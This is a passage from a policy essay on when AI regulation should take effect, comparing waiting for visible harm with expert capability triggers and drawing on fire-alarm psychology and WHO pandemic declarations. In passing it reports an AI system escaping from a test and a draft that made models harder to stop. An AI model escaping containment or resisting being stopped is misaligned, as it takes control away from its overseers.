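The best argument for waiting for visible harm is about consent. A capability threshold gives a few specialists great influence over a technology that more than a billion people use, and few voters can check their work. After a visible disaster, legislators have a mandate, and companies find it harder to portray the rule as one faction's obsession. Rules with broad support are also more likely to survive a change of government.

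However, a legislature can consent in advance by debating a threshold and passing it into law before any model reaches it. Legislatures often let specialists apply standards this way, as when a regulator certifies an aircraft. The public may not be waiting for more proof, either. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September 2026 poll in which half of US adults said AI development should be paused. A rule that waits for a disaster to prove the danger also lacks the consent of the people the disaster would harm.

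Waiting also gives some protection against speculative or self-interested warnings, because deaths and stolen money are much harder to exaggerate than a benchmark score. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 language model for fear of misuse. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. A rule based on the first warning would have restricted a model that now looks harmless. Warnings can also be self-interested, because companies that sell AI run many of the tests, and the largest can afford safety rules that would ruin a small competitor.

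Self-interest can also lead companies to favour late action. Critics accused Anthropic of protecting its business with a draft that made its models harder to stop. A harm trigger guards against exaggerated warnings but not false reassurance, while independent testing guards against both.

A third reason to wait is that early rules can outlive the conditions they were written for. In 1865, the British Parliament limited self-propelled vehicles to four miles an hour on country roads and required someone to walk ahead of each one with a red flag. The law was meant for heavy steam engines, but it also covered the first motor cars, and Parliament did not exempt light vehicles until 1896. *Trust but Verify* warns that a premature response to AI could likewise entrench ineffective policies. An expiry date would have helped with the 1865 law, as it would with AI rules, though legislatures sometimes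 renew temporary rules out of habit.

Rules written after the event can also be better targeted. The European Commission's first proposal for the AI Act, in 2021, regulated systems by their intended use and had no specific duties for general-purpose models. Legislators had to add those duties during the negotiations. Drafters who had thought only about public release similarly learned from the Hugging Face break-in.

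In 2024, Anthropic itself made this argument in a letter to California legislators about SB 1047, the safety bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed. In the letter, which *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments* discusses, the company called for "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement". It argued that catastrophes were still hypothetical and best practices unsettled, so the law should hold companies responsible for disasters that happened and leave the precautions to them.

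Liability works best as a deterrent when a company could pay for the damage. A developer worth $2 billion has little more to lose from a $50 billion disaster than from a $2 billion one, because either would bankrupt it. Liability also does little to deter somebody who downloads an open-weight model and can't be traced. By June 2026, Anthropic itself wanted mandatory testing and independent evaluation before any catastrophe.

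The calculation of the value of waiting suggested that the case for waiting is strong when harms are small enough to repair and much weaker for mass casualties.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Much of the academic argument about timing is over what should count as evidence. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and colleagues argued that policymakers needed a better scientific understanding of AI risk. They wanted research on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of existing tools, along with more transparency from developers and better early warning systems.

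The proposal called for a blueprint that would match conditions, such as a particular capability or a demonstrated harm, with possible responses, so that the government would have a plan ready before the evidence arrived. Either expert or public recognition could trigger the plan.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell respond to calls of this kind. They agree that evidence is indispensable, but argue that a very high standard of proof makes governments systematically neglect some risks. Companies choose what to disclose, and researchers find it easier to study familiar, easily measured harms. A lack of evidence may therefore mean only that nobody in a position to find it has looked. Casper and his colleagues also point out that the tobacco industry around 1965 and the fossil fuel industry around 1985 used demands for more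 evidence to delay regulation.

They propose starting with regulations that produce evidence. Their 15 goals include registering models, requiring independent risk assessments, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Most of these don't restrict anyone from building or releasing a model, and Bommasani and colleagues would probably accept many of them. The two groups mainly disagree about what a government should do while the evidence is incomplete.

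The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025 by an expert group that Newsom commissioned, takes a position between the two. Bommasani also worked on it. The report accepts that policy should rest on evidence, but it counts simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with other industries as well as harm that has already happened. Its example is that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage.

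SB 53 follows the report in requiring transparency and protecting whistleblowers, and it makes large developers publish how they assess catastrophic risk. Its definition of an incident is narrower than what the report counts as evidence, because most of the events it lists count only once they have caused harm. California collects some evidence of danger before harm occurs but has no rule that imposes restrictions in response to it.

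Bommasani and colleagues do not say who would have to carry out the prepared response. If the blueprint binds nobody, governments could fail to act on it, just as they let the AI milestones pass without acting. Bommasani and colleagues also do not say how much evidence is enough, which matters a great deal when companies hold most of it.

Casper and colleagues explain why missing evidence should not reassure a government, but their 15 goals do not include a threshold for how strong a suspicion must be to justify stopping a model. The tobacco comparison does not provide that threshold, because by 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Regulators then faced a reluctant industry but had strong evidence, whereas an AI regulator may have to decide before the evidence is strong.

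The California report recommends thresholds that can change as the technology does, but it does not specify how serious a simulation result or test failure must be to justify restricting a model. It also deliberately takes no position on particular bills, so the legislators who relied on it had to set that threshold themselves.

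## Judging whether the public will notice in time

A rule that waits for visible harm depends on people noticing the harm while there is still time to act. A drafter considering such a rule should ask four questions about the capability it would control:

1. Can outsiders see it?
2. Does it arrive suddenly?
3. Will it be clear that AI caused the harm?
4. Will people admit to being alarmed?

A "no" to any of these questions can add months or years to the recognition lag. They overlap with the criteria in *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay on which AI disasters would lead to effective action. The essay adds that the disaster has to surprise people and turn them against further AI development, and that somebody needs to have a workable policy ready when it happens.

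### What outsiders can see

The public mostly sees the AI that companies sell. Developers test their strongest models in private and often restrict the riskiest functions after release, as OpenAI did with Astra. These restrictions protect the public but also hide dangerous abilities from view. A customer who asks Astra to break into a network will usually get a refusal and could easily conclude that the model can't do it.

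Governments hide more of their AI use. About 80,000 US military personnel use the Maven Smart System, which uses AI to find targets in sensor data. According to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, language models made targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Much of this work is classified, and the military introduced the system in stages, so there was no single moment that could have alarmed the public.

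Even an open demonstration of a dangerous capability may do little to alert the public. When a model breaks into a network, an onlooker sees text scrolling down a screen, which a lot of ordinary software also produces. Most people only notice when something they use stops working. In 2015, hackers cut the power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. In 2021, criminals got into the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier. The company shut its pipeline as a precaution, and drivers queued for petrol. The Ukrainian attack was more sophisticated, but it made little lasting impression outside the security world. Rules triggered by public alarm will therefore tend to depend on how much an attack inconveniences people, which is a poor guide to what attackers can do.

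### Sudden changes and slow ones

People get used to slow changes. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (2019), Moore, Obradovich and colleagues measured how long people take to get used to unusual temperatures. They collected 2.18 billion tweets posted from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and picked out those that contained weather words. For each county and week, they compared the number of weather tweets with how far the temperature was from its 1981–1990 average for that week. They also included the same week's temperatures in each of the previous 15 years, to see whether people commented less on unusual temperatures after several unusual years. They controlled for rain, humidity, cloud cover and the number of Twitter users.

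People tweeted more about the weather when a cold week was colder than usual or a hot, humid week was hotter than usual. But after about five years of similar cold, they no longer found it remarkable. The effect of heat faded even faster, although that estimate is less precise. People seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, and the most recent of those years counted most.

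People had stopped remarking on unusual temperatures, but the temperatures still bothered them. The researchers also scored the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather, and unusual temperatures still made it worse after five to ten years. A regulator should therefore not take a fall in public comment as a sign that a danger has passed.

This finding does not carry over directly to AI. Five years of warming is small compared with ordinary swings in the weather, so people's expectations can keep up. If hacking ability kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow more than a thousandfold in four years. Anyone who compared the latest models with those from four years earlier would almost certainly find the new ones remarkable, so AI would probably keep surprising people.

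But the number of repetitions may matter more than the five years. Early March comes once a year, so people who live through five years of unusual cold at that time experience it only about five times. If people adjust after roughly five repetitions, they could get used to startling AI announcements after five of them, which can come within a few months. The study wasn't designed to separate the effect of time from the effect of repetition. It also concerns weather, which people feel directly, whereas most people only read about what AI can do.

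Moore and colleagues caution that their results apply to average temperatures, and that people may get used to storms, floods and wildfires less easily. An AI attack that closes a hospital is more like a storm, but people may get used to monthly gains in the ability to carry out such an attack, as they do to slow warming. A rule that has to respond to those gains therefore needs a numerical threshold.

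A regulator can make slow change easier to notice by reporting it as yes-or-no outcomes. *Perceived impact of climate change* (2025) describes experiments in which 799 people judged the impact of climate change to be greater when they saw yes-or-no data, such as whether a lake froze each winter, than when they saw average temperatures. The effect was moderate, at 0.4 standard deviations. For hacking, a regulator could similarly announce that a model has completed a whole attack unaided for the first time, instead of reporting that its average score has risen from 16 steps to 22.

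False alarms can also make people less responsive to later warnings. In 2022, people ridiculed the Google engineer Blake Lemoine for claiming that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. In *The Lemoine Effect*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a halt to frontier AI development, argue that the most easily alarmed person raises every alarm about AI too early, and others rightly dismiss it. They say that once the technology has improved and the worry is more reasonable, people have learned to ignore it. This pattern does not always hold, since politicians took notice when an AI system escaped from a test, even though people had worried about such escapes for years. But it is a good reason to make early warnings specific, so that an error about one ability does not discredit warnings about others.

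### Whether people will blame AI

People can notice a harm without connecting it to its cause. In a survey of 1,605 people, *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* found that record-hot days made respondents slightly more likely to think the year's heat had been excessive, but had no detectable effect on whether respondents believed in climate change.

A pandemic that somebody started with AI's help would be much harder to trace. Scientists still dispute the origins of Covid-19 and the 1918 influenza, and a pathogen might carry no sign that AI had helped design it. The best evidence would probably be the developer's records of conversations with the model, but the developer may have deleted them or want to hide them. A careful attacker could also spread the work over several accounts, or use an open-weight model that leaves no records with anyone. SB 53 applies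 to harm to which a frontier model "materially contributed". A rule with that trigger might not take effect even after the disaster its drafters feared most, because nobody could show that a model had contributed.

Hacking usually leaves better evidence. When attackers broke into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, the speed of their code changes was a clear sign that they were using AI agents. But after a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, AI involvement remained unconfirmed. Drafters can reduce this problem by requiring developers to keep records for a fixed period and by letting officials act on a reasonable suspicion that AI was involved.

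### The fire alarm argument

Even people who see a danger and know its cause may hesitate to speak up. In 2017, Yudkowsky argued that there would be no "fire alarm" for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual work that people can. In his account, a fire alarm works mainly by creating common knowledge. Everyone knows that it has gone off and that everyone else knows too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. The alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, since most alarms are false.

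He based this on an experiment in Latané and Darley's *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room through a vent.

| Who was in the room | How often somebody reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% |
| Three students | 38% (3 of 8 groups) |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% |

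If each student in a group of three had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, someone would have reported it in 98 per cent of groups. There were only eight groups, but even the top of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share that reported it is 76 per cent. The students who did not report the smoke said afterwards that they had decided it was not a fire. Some thought it was steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two suggested a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Almost all claimed to have paid little attention to the others in the room.

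Yudkowsky thought that people were holding back from acting on the danger of AI, and that no future event would change this, because every sign would be open to dispute. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mostly concluded that chess was easier for machines than they had thought. He also doubted that experts would see the moment coming. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he and his brother achieved it. Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of leading AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers.

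He suggested that anyone who feels too uncertain to act should imagine that everyone else shares their estimate of the danger and agrees that acting on it is right. If they would then act without hesitation, their real worry is what other people will think. Officials could try this test before they ask for another study. A reader of *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quoted a related point by the writer Gwern, that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". An event that alarms one person can look to another like a bug that somebody will soon fix.

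#### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, a researcher who has surveyed AI experts about the technology's risks, thinks Yudkowsky is wrong about fire alarms because people often ignore them (Grace 2021). In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment that added a smoke alarm, a woman on her own got up to investigate, but people sitting with calm actors stayed where they were. In another filmed test, people who heard a fire alarm waited for instructions, then moved quickly when somebody in a vest told them to leave. A 1979 fire in a Woolworths shop killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some diners had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. Grace is cautious about that case because the alarm may have come too late.

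This evidence is mostly anecdotal, and the presence of calm actors would probably slow anyone's response. It shows that an alarm does not reliably get a hesitating group to act, but not how often alarms fail.

Grace suggests several other reasons why alarms work when they do. They wake people who are asleep, and their noise is unbearable. They also give a cautious person a reason to leave besides their own fear. Often an authority has decided in advance, when there was nothing to be embarrassed about, that everyone must leave, so the person who leaves is only following a rule.

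Grace also doubts that society needs a single alarm. Concern about damage to the ozone layer began with a few people, who investigated and persuaded others. US restrictions followed a supportive report from the National Academy of Sciences in 1976. Biologists met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA after a handful of them had raised worries that colleagues disputed to the end. Grace thinks concern normally spreads this way, with one person casually mentioning a possible danger, another agreeing, and someone investigating.

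Embarrassment may not fully explain the paralysis either. In an earlier experiment by Latané and Darley, people who overheard a stranger having a seizure were slower to help if they believed others could hear it too, even though nobody could see them react. *The Kitty Genovese Murder* (2007) calls this bystander effect one of the most robust findings in social psychology. The most influential explanation is that each person feels less responsible when others are present. A rule can address this by naming the official who has to act.

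Bystanders are more likely to act when the danger is unmistakable. The podcast Skeptoid describes a study of video footage from three places, which found that somebody intervened in about 90 per cent of street conflicts, most often when the most people were present. Many AI dangers are harder to recognize than a street fight, and more like smoke that could be mistaken for steam.

#### What survives of each argument

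Yudkowsky's claim that no single event will convince everybody still looks right, and the break-ins of 2026 did not end the argument. But he also expected people's uncertainty to stay much the same until very near the end. That looks wrong, because legislators are now drafting bills and voters are telling pollsters they want a pause, which better fits Grace's account of gradually rising concern.

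The process Grace describes may still be too slow for AI, and she herself suspected that people would agree to act too late. Scientists had years to persuade one another about the ozone layer and recombinant DNA, whereas AI's hacking ability doubles every few months.

For a drafter, the most useful point in her reply is that people build fire alarms. She recommends choosing measurable benchmarks ahead of time, getting respected bodies to agree on what they mean and which precautions should follow, and publishing how close AI is to reaching them. An expert trigger is an alarm of this kind. OpenAI's on-call staff apparently had no such rule in June, or at least none that made them stop the evaluation. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay added that people obey fire alarms because schools drilled them as children. Regulators and developers could likewise practise a shutdown before they need one.

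### When a visible event produces a law

Political scientists have a more hopeful account of public alarm. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon described three streams that usually run separately: the problems people worry about, the solutions specialists work on, and politics, which includes elections and the public mood. A "policy window" opens when the three come together. People who have promoted a solution for years can then attach it to a current problem, but they have to act quickly, because attention soon moves elsewhere. Moore and colleagues cite Kingdon to explain why habituation matters. If people remark on unusual heat only briefly, the windows for climate policy will be short.

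Disasters can create a chance to pass new rules. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) calls them focusing events, which are sudden and fairly rare, do harm or show that greater harm is possible, and affect a particular place or group. The public and policymakers learn of them at almost the same time, so officials have little chance to play them down. In March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground and spilled millions of gallons of oil off Alaska. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade, but President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the accident. Legislators had drafts to work from, environmental groups were organised, and nobody could doubt where the oil had come from. Birkland found that hurricanes did less to change policy than earthquakes, partly because a community of earthquake scientists and engineers was pressing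 for particular reforms.

The Oil Pollution Act, signed 17 months after the Exxon Valdez spill, is the best case for a rule that waits for public recognition. The *AI Kill Switch Act* partly fits this pattern, since its sponsors had a draft ready when news of the break-in arrived. But at AISI's doubling time, AI hacking ability would grow about twelvefold in 17 months. After the Oil Pollution Act was signed, shipowners still had until 2015 to phase out the last single-hulled tankers.

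Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI disaster will serve as a useful warning. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first. Any disaster that people survive would come from a weaker system, so they may draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could say that the world urgently needed better AI to defend itself. Anthropic made a version of this argument after hackers misused its Claude model in 2025, saying that the same abilities were crucial for defence.

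They add that governments often respond badly to shocks. Some biosecurity experts had long warned about research that makes viruses more dangerous. Covid-19, which may have come from a laboratory leak, killed millions of people, yet such research was still largely unrestricted worldwide in August 2025. After terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan organised the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq as well as Afghanistan's.

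Both examples can be read differently. Covid-19 is a poor test of whether disasters lead to good laws, because nobody could establish its cause. The Iraq war fits Kingdon's theory rather well, since some American officials already wanted the war and used the opportunity. Yudkowsky and Soares accept much of this. They think a shock could help if people in government had a good response prepared, and they mention the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, after which NASA found the probable causes and later landed six crews on the Moon. They therefore disagree with Kingdon and Birkland mainly about whether a suitable event will come in time. A legislature can draft a bill in advance, though nobody can promise that such an event will come.

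### Applying the four questions

The answers differ a lot between capabilities. Those in the table are judgements, and a drafter with better information should change them.

| Capability | Can outsiders see it? | Is it sudden? | Is AI clearly the cause? | Will people admit alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking that shuts down a public service | Yes, once the service stops | Yes | Often, if investigators get the records | Probably |
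| Help with making a biological weapon | Only after an outbreak | Yes | Probably not | Yes, but mainly about the disease |
| Faster military targeting | Hardly, because much of it is secret | No | Yes, to those who know of it | Unlikely among officials who want the advantage |
| Automated AI research | Hardly, because it happens inside companies | Probably not | Yes, but the harm may come much later | Unlikely until something goes wrong |

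A rule triggered by visible harm has a reasonable chance of taking effect after attacks on public services, but only once the first victims have suffered. For biological weapons, such a trigger could fail even after an outbreak, so the rule has to rely on tests of what models can do. Secret military systems need inspectors with security clearance, because neither the public nor most outside experts can examine them. Automated AI research is the hardest case, because METR has found that the relevant abilities are also becoming harder to measure. Rules for that case may have to impose basic duties, such as monitoring and access for inspectors, on every leading developer before any sign of danger appears.

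## Comparing with alarms for epidemics

Public health officials have also had to choose between acting on test results and waiting for visible harm, and records of dates and deaths make it possible to judge their choices. Since 2007, the International Health Regulations have used a trigger based on expert recognition. They allow the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) to declare a global emergency using laboratory results and case reports, before most people have heard of the disease.

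### How the WHO alarm works

The regulations bind nearly every country. WHO set up the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response to review the handling of COVID-19, and the Independent Panel's *COVID-19* (2023), a report first released in May 2021, describes the procedure as it stood then:

1. A country that detects an urgent event, such as a cluster of unexplained deaths, has 48 hours to assess it.
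2. The country must notify WHO within 24 hours of that assessment if the event meets at least two of four conditions. These are a serious impact on public health, an unusual or unexpected character, a significant risk of international spread, and a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions.
3. The Director-General takes advice from an emergency committee of outside experts. The affected country can put its case to them.
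4. The Director-General decides whether the event is a "public health emergency of international concern". It has to be extraordinary, endanger other countries through the spread of disease, and potentially need a coordinated international response.

WHO can learn of an outbreak without waiting for the affected country to report it. On 31 December 2019, it learned of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, China, through a message from Taiwan's disease control agency, an alert on the online service ProMED, and a public notice that WHO staff in China spotted.

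The regulations are strict about reporting a danger, but a declaration obliges hardly anyone to act on it. The Director-General issues temporary recommendations, which lapse after three months unless renewed, and countries are free to ignore them. A country that restricts travel or trade more than WHO advises must explain why, but WHO can't punish it. In May 2026, WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) advised against any country closing its borders, because closures push travellers towards unmonitored crossings. The United States imposed entry restrictions anyway, according to EMJ's *WHO Declares Ebola Outbreak Global Health Emergency*.

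### Three declarations, from 2009 to 2020

| Outbreak | First report to WHO | Emergency declared | Days between | Known cases at declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 18 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 7 | About 25 confirmed |
| Ebola in West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 | 1,711 reported |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 | About 7,800 confirmed |

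#### H1N1 influenza

The H1N1 declaration was the first under the regulations and the fastest of the three. American laboratories had found a new influenza virus in two Californian children, and Mexico had an outbreak of severe pneumonia. WHO dates the committee's first meeting to 25 April, and the Director-General, Margaret Chan, declared an emergency the same day.

Most of the later criticism concerned a second step, on 11 June, when Chan declared an influenza pandemic under a separate six-phase scale. The scale measured how widely a virus had spread, but not how severe it was. Several governments had signed vaccine purchase contracts that took effect at phase six. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated fewer than 6 million people. A Council of Europe report in 2010 complained of wasted public money, and the *BMJ* reported that some experts who had advised WHO on pandemic planning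 had ties to vaccine makers. An independent review in 2011 found no evidence that commercial interests had swayed the decision, but it criticised WHO for keeping the committee's membership secret and for lacking a measure of severity.

The charge of overreaction is only partly fair. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but a 2012 study led by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated the real figure at roughly 150,000 to 575,000. That is similar to an ordinary influenza season, although the victims were much younger. The alarm was accurate about the virus and how far it would spread. The mistake was to tie expensive purchases to a threshold that did not account for how dangerous the disease was. An AI rule that imposes heavy safeguards on the basis of training compute alone has the same fault.

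#### Ebola in West Africa

In the 2014 Ebola epidemic, the delay came after the measurement. A laboratory had identified Ebola in Guinea by late March, and in June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) said the epidemic was out of control. Margaret Chan, director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO), did not convene the emergency committee until 6 August. The Associated Press later obtained internal emails showing that senior WHO staff had discussed declaring an emergency in June and worried that it would anger the affected countries and hurt their economies. Reported deaths had reached 932 by early August, and the epidemic eventually killed more than 11,300 people. Because the laboratory result was clear from the start, better tests would not have shortened the 138-day delay before the declaration, but a deadline for convening the committee might have.

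#### COVID-19

Chinese experts confirmed on 20 January 2020 that the new coronavirus was passing from person to person. The World Health Organization's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and split over whether to recommend declaring an emergency. It met again on 30 January, after the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, had returned from China, and he declared an emergency that day. There were then 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China.

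The Independent Panel thinks the outbreak probably met the criteria by 22 January. It also thinks WHO could have told countries to assume that the virus was spreading between people unless the evidence showed otherwise. WHO had mentioned the possibility, but its practice was to base advice on the balance of existing evidence. For a new respiratory virus, the panel preferred acting when spread between people had not been ruled out to waiting until it had been shown.

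### The COVID-19 date that governments acted on

WHO would have gained eight days by declaring the emergency on 22 January instead of 30 January. Governments lost far more time after the declaration. According to the panel, most took concerted action only in March, after WHO began calling COVID-19 a pandemic on the 11th. In the 41 days between the declaration and 11 March, known cases outside China rose from 98 to about 37,000, doubling roughly every five days, though wider testing explains part of the increase.

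The word "pandemic" had no legal force. The regulations of the time did not use it, and the emergency declaration was already WHO's highest level of alert. WHO adopted the word partly out of frustration at how little governments had done.

The evidence doesn't show that a better-known word would have saved six weeks. Italy locked down nationally on 9 March, two days before WHO used the word "pandemic", because its northern hospitals were overwhelmed. Spain, France and the United Kingdom followed over the next two weeks as their own cases mounted. The word, the local cases and the pictures from Italian hospitals all came at about the same time, and nobody can now separate their effects. I would give the word some credit, but full hospitals look like the stronger cause.

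The panel gives two reasons for the lost month of February. Most governments did not understand the threat or know how to respond, and waiting seemed less burdensome than acting while the consequences were uncertain. The alarm's name can't have helped, since few people outside public health knew what a "public health emergency of international concern" was. People may also have grown used to such alarms, because WHO had kept one in force over polio since 2014.

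Some governments acted on the expert alarm, or even before it. The panel compared 28 countries and found that those that recognised the threat early and responded fully fared much better than those that waited. Several of the successful countries, mostly in Asia, had rebuilt their health agencies after the SARS epidemic of 2003 and already had command structures and plans. Geography and border controls may account for some of their success. Still, although every country received the same declaration on the same day, those with a prepared response were more likely to act on it. An expert trigger can work without public recognition of the danger if someone has decided beforehand what actions it requires.

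### What a week of delay cost

Britain locked down on 23 March 2020. In its November 2025 report on government decisions, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry estimated that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England during the first wave, up to 1 July, by about 23,000, or 48 per cent. The Inquiry also thought that earlier and milder measures, such as isolating sick people and their households, might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

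The figure matches a model that Edward Knock and colleagues at Imperial College London published in 2021. They fitted it to English data on deaths, hospital admissions and tests, then simulated locking down a week earlier. Deaths in the model fell from 48,600 to 25,600, with a 95 per cent range of 15,900 to 38,400, so the earlier lockdown could have saved between about 10,000 and 33,000 lives.

Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman of Columbia University did a similar exercise for the United States. They modelled infections in each county and the movement of people between counties. They estimated how far transmission fell after 15 March 2020, then simulated the same falls happening earlier. In the version they released in May 2020, acting one week earlier would have avoided about 36,000 of the 65,000 deaths recorded by 3 May, and acting two weeks earlier would have avoided about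 54,000.

In both countries, then, a week's delay roughly doubled the deaths. Both models assume that people would have changed their behaviour just as much a week earlier. That is a large assumption, because much of the change was voluntary. People stayed at home because they had seen the news from Italy or knew somebody who was ill, and a government order in early March would have reached a less frightened public. The models move the whole fall in transmission forward, so they count some of the effect of fear as an effect of the order. The statistician Simon Wood has gone further and argued that new infections in England were probably falling before the lockdown began.

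A second objection is that the estimates stop early. People who escaped infection in the spring could still catch the virus in the winter, before most were vaccinated, so some of the deaths might only have been postponed. Neither estimate subtracts the harm that lockdowns did to schooling, jobs and other medical care, although a shorter lockdown would have reduced that harm too.

British advisers also underestimated at first how fast the epidemic was growing. In mid-March they thought it was doubling every five to seven days, but by 23 March they estimated that intensive-care cases were doubling every three to four days. Over two weeks, cases grow about fivefold if they double every six days, and sixteenfold if they double every three and a half. Anyone who used too long a doubling time in the warning-time formula would make the same mistake.

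These objections reduce the estimates, probably by a lot in Wood's version, but don't reverse them. The first objection even strengthens the case for telling people about a danger early, because an order works better when the public already believes in the threat.

### A false alarm: swine flu in 1976

In February 1976, an army recruit died of influenza at Fort Dix, New Jersey. Laboratories found that he and several other soldiers had a virus related to swine flu, and blood tests later suggested that up to 230 soldiers had caught it. Specialists thought it resembled the 1918 virus, which had killed about 675,000 Americans. They knew that few people under 50 had any immunity and that nobody had found the virus spreading outside the base.

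In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg put the experts' private estimates of the chance of a pandemic at roughly 2 to 20 per cent. President Gerald Ford's advisers told him that a pandemic was possible but did not give him a figure, and on 24 March 1976 he announced a programme to vaccinate the whole country.

Vaccination began on 1 October. About 45 million people, a fifth of the population, had the injection before officials stopped the programme on 16 December. By then doctors had reported cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. The pandemic never came, but the vaccine caused about one extra case of the syndrome for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or some 450 cases, and around 30 people died.

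The outcome alone doesn't prove that the decision was foolish, though it looks that way now. Suppose the chance of a pandemic was only 2 per cent and the vaccine would have prevented 50,000 deaths. The expected saving was then 1,000 lives, far more than were lost to the vaccine, so the rule for acting under uncertainty supports the government's decision to prepare.

The government had a weaker case for vaccinating people before the virus had spread. Russell Alexander, a member of its vaccine advisory committee, had asked whether it might be better to stockpile the vaccine and wait for signs of spread. The objection was that influenza could cross the country faster than officials could hand out the doses. That was a serious concern in March, but by September the southern hemisphere's influenza season had passed without the virus appearing, which made the case for waiting much stronger. Neustadt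 and Fineberg's main complaint was that the government had treated making the vaccine and using it as one decision, and had set no date to reconsider.

The damage to trust is harder to measure than the number of paralysis cases. Newspapers called the programme a fiasco, and the director of the CDC lost his job. But a Gallup poll in late August had found that only about half of Americans intended to have the injection, so doubts about the programme predated the nerve disorder. The episode probably did make it harder to persuade people to heed a later warning about influenza. People harmed by a needless safeguard can be identified and can sue, whereas nobody could identify the people whom an earlier British lockdown would have saved. Drafters can therefore expect false alarms to do an agency more political damage than missed alarms of the same size.

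### Bonds that paid out on counted deaths

The World Bank's pandemic bonds, by contrast, had a trigger that required no judgement. The bank sold $320 million of them in 2017. Investors earned high interest but would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak of a listed disease grew large enough. The bank would then pass that money to poor countries to fight the outbreak.

For Ebola, the main conditions were:

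- at least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began;
- at least 250 people had died;
- at least 20 of the deaths were in a second country;
- the number of cases was still growing.

An Ebola epidemic in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) began in August 2018 and killed 2,287 people, nine times the number required for the bonds to pay out. The bonds paid nothing, because neighbouring Uganda had only a handful of deaths. Uganda's success in containing the disease therefore helped keep the money from the DRC. A separate fund of donors' money, with looser conditions, paid about $60 million.

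COVID-19 did meet the similar conditions for coronaviruses. The 12 weeks ended in late March 2020, but by the first calculation, cases in the eligible countries were not growing fast enough to satisfy the bonds' formula. The firm doing the calculations confirmed on 17 April that the outbreak had qualified, 108 days after WHO first learned of it and 78 days after the emergency declaration. By then, the world had more than two million confirmed cases. The bonds paid $196 million to 64 countries, about $3 million each. The bank dropped its plans for a second issue.

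Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, argued in *Nature* in 2019 that money for an outbreak is most useful at the start, and that the bank's pandemic bonds held it back until many people had died. The bank chose this design because investors want conditions that nobody can manipulate, and a count of deaths is more predictable than a committee's opinion. In 2016 the bank claimed that such a scheme could have released $100 million for West Africa by July 2014. If so, a condition based on deaths would have released money before WHO's experts declared an emergency in August.

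That is a point in favour of numerical triggers, for AI rules too, because a fixed threshold doesn't depend on officials' willingness to act. But each extra condition in the bonds gave the trigger another way to fail, and the second-country rule failed in the kind of epidemic the bonds were meant to cover. The single-incident requirement in California's AI law could fail in a similar way. Drafters can find such faults by testing the conditions against past disasters before making them law.

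### The amended regulations and Ebola in 2026

Countries agreed in June 2024 to amend the International Health Regulations, and the amendments took effect in September 2025, though the United States rejected them. The main change to the alarm is a new top level, the "pandemic emergency". It applies to an infectious disease that needs a rapid international response and that is spreading widely in several countries, overwhelming their health systems and disrupting their societies or economies, or is at high risk of doing so. This gives a legal meaning to the word "pandemic", which governments had waited for in 2020. The amendments also set up a mechanism to coordinate funding, but they did not make WHO's recommendations binding. Negotiators dropped a proposal for an "early action alert" below the level of an emergency.

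A higher level of alarm is also declared later. If governments learn to wait for it, they could respond even less to the ordinary declaration than they did in January 2020.

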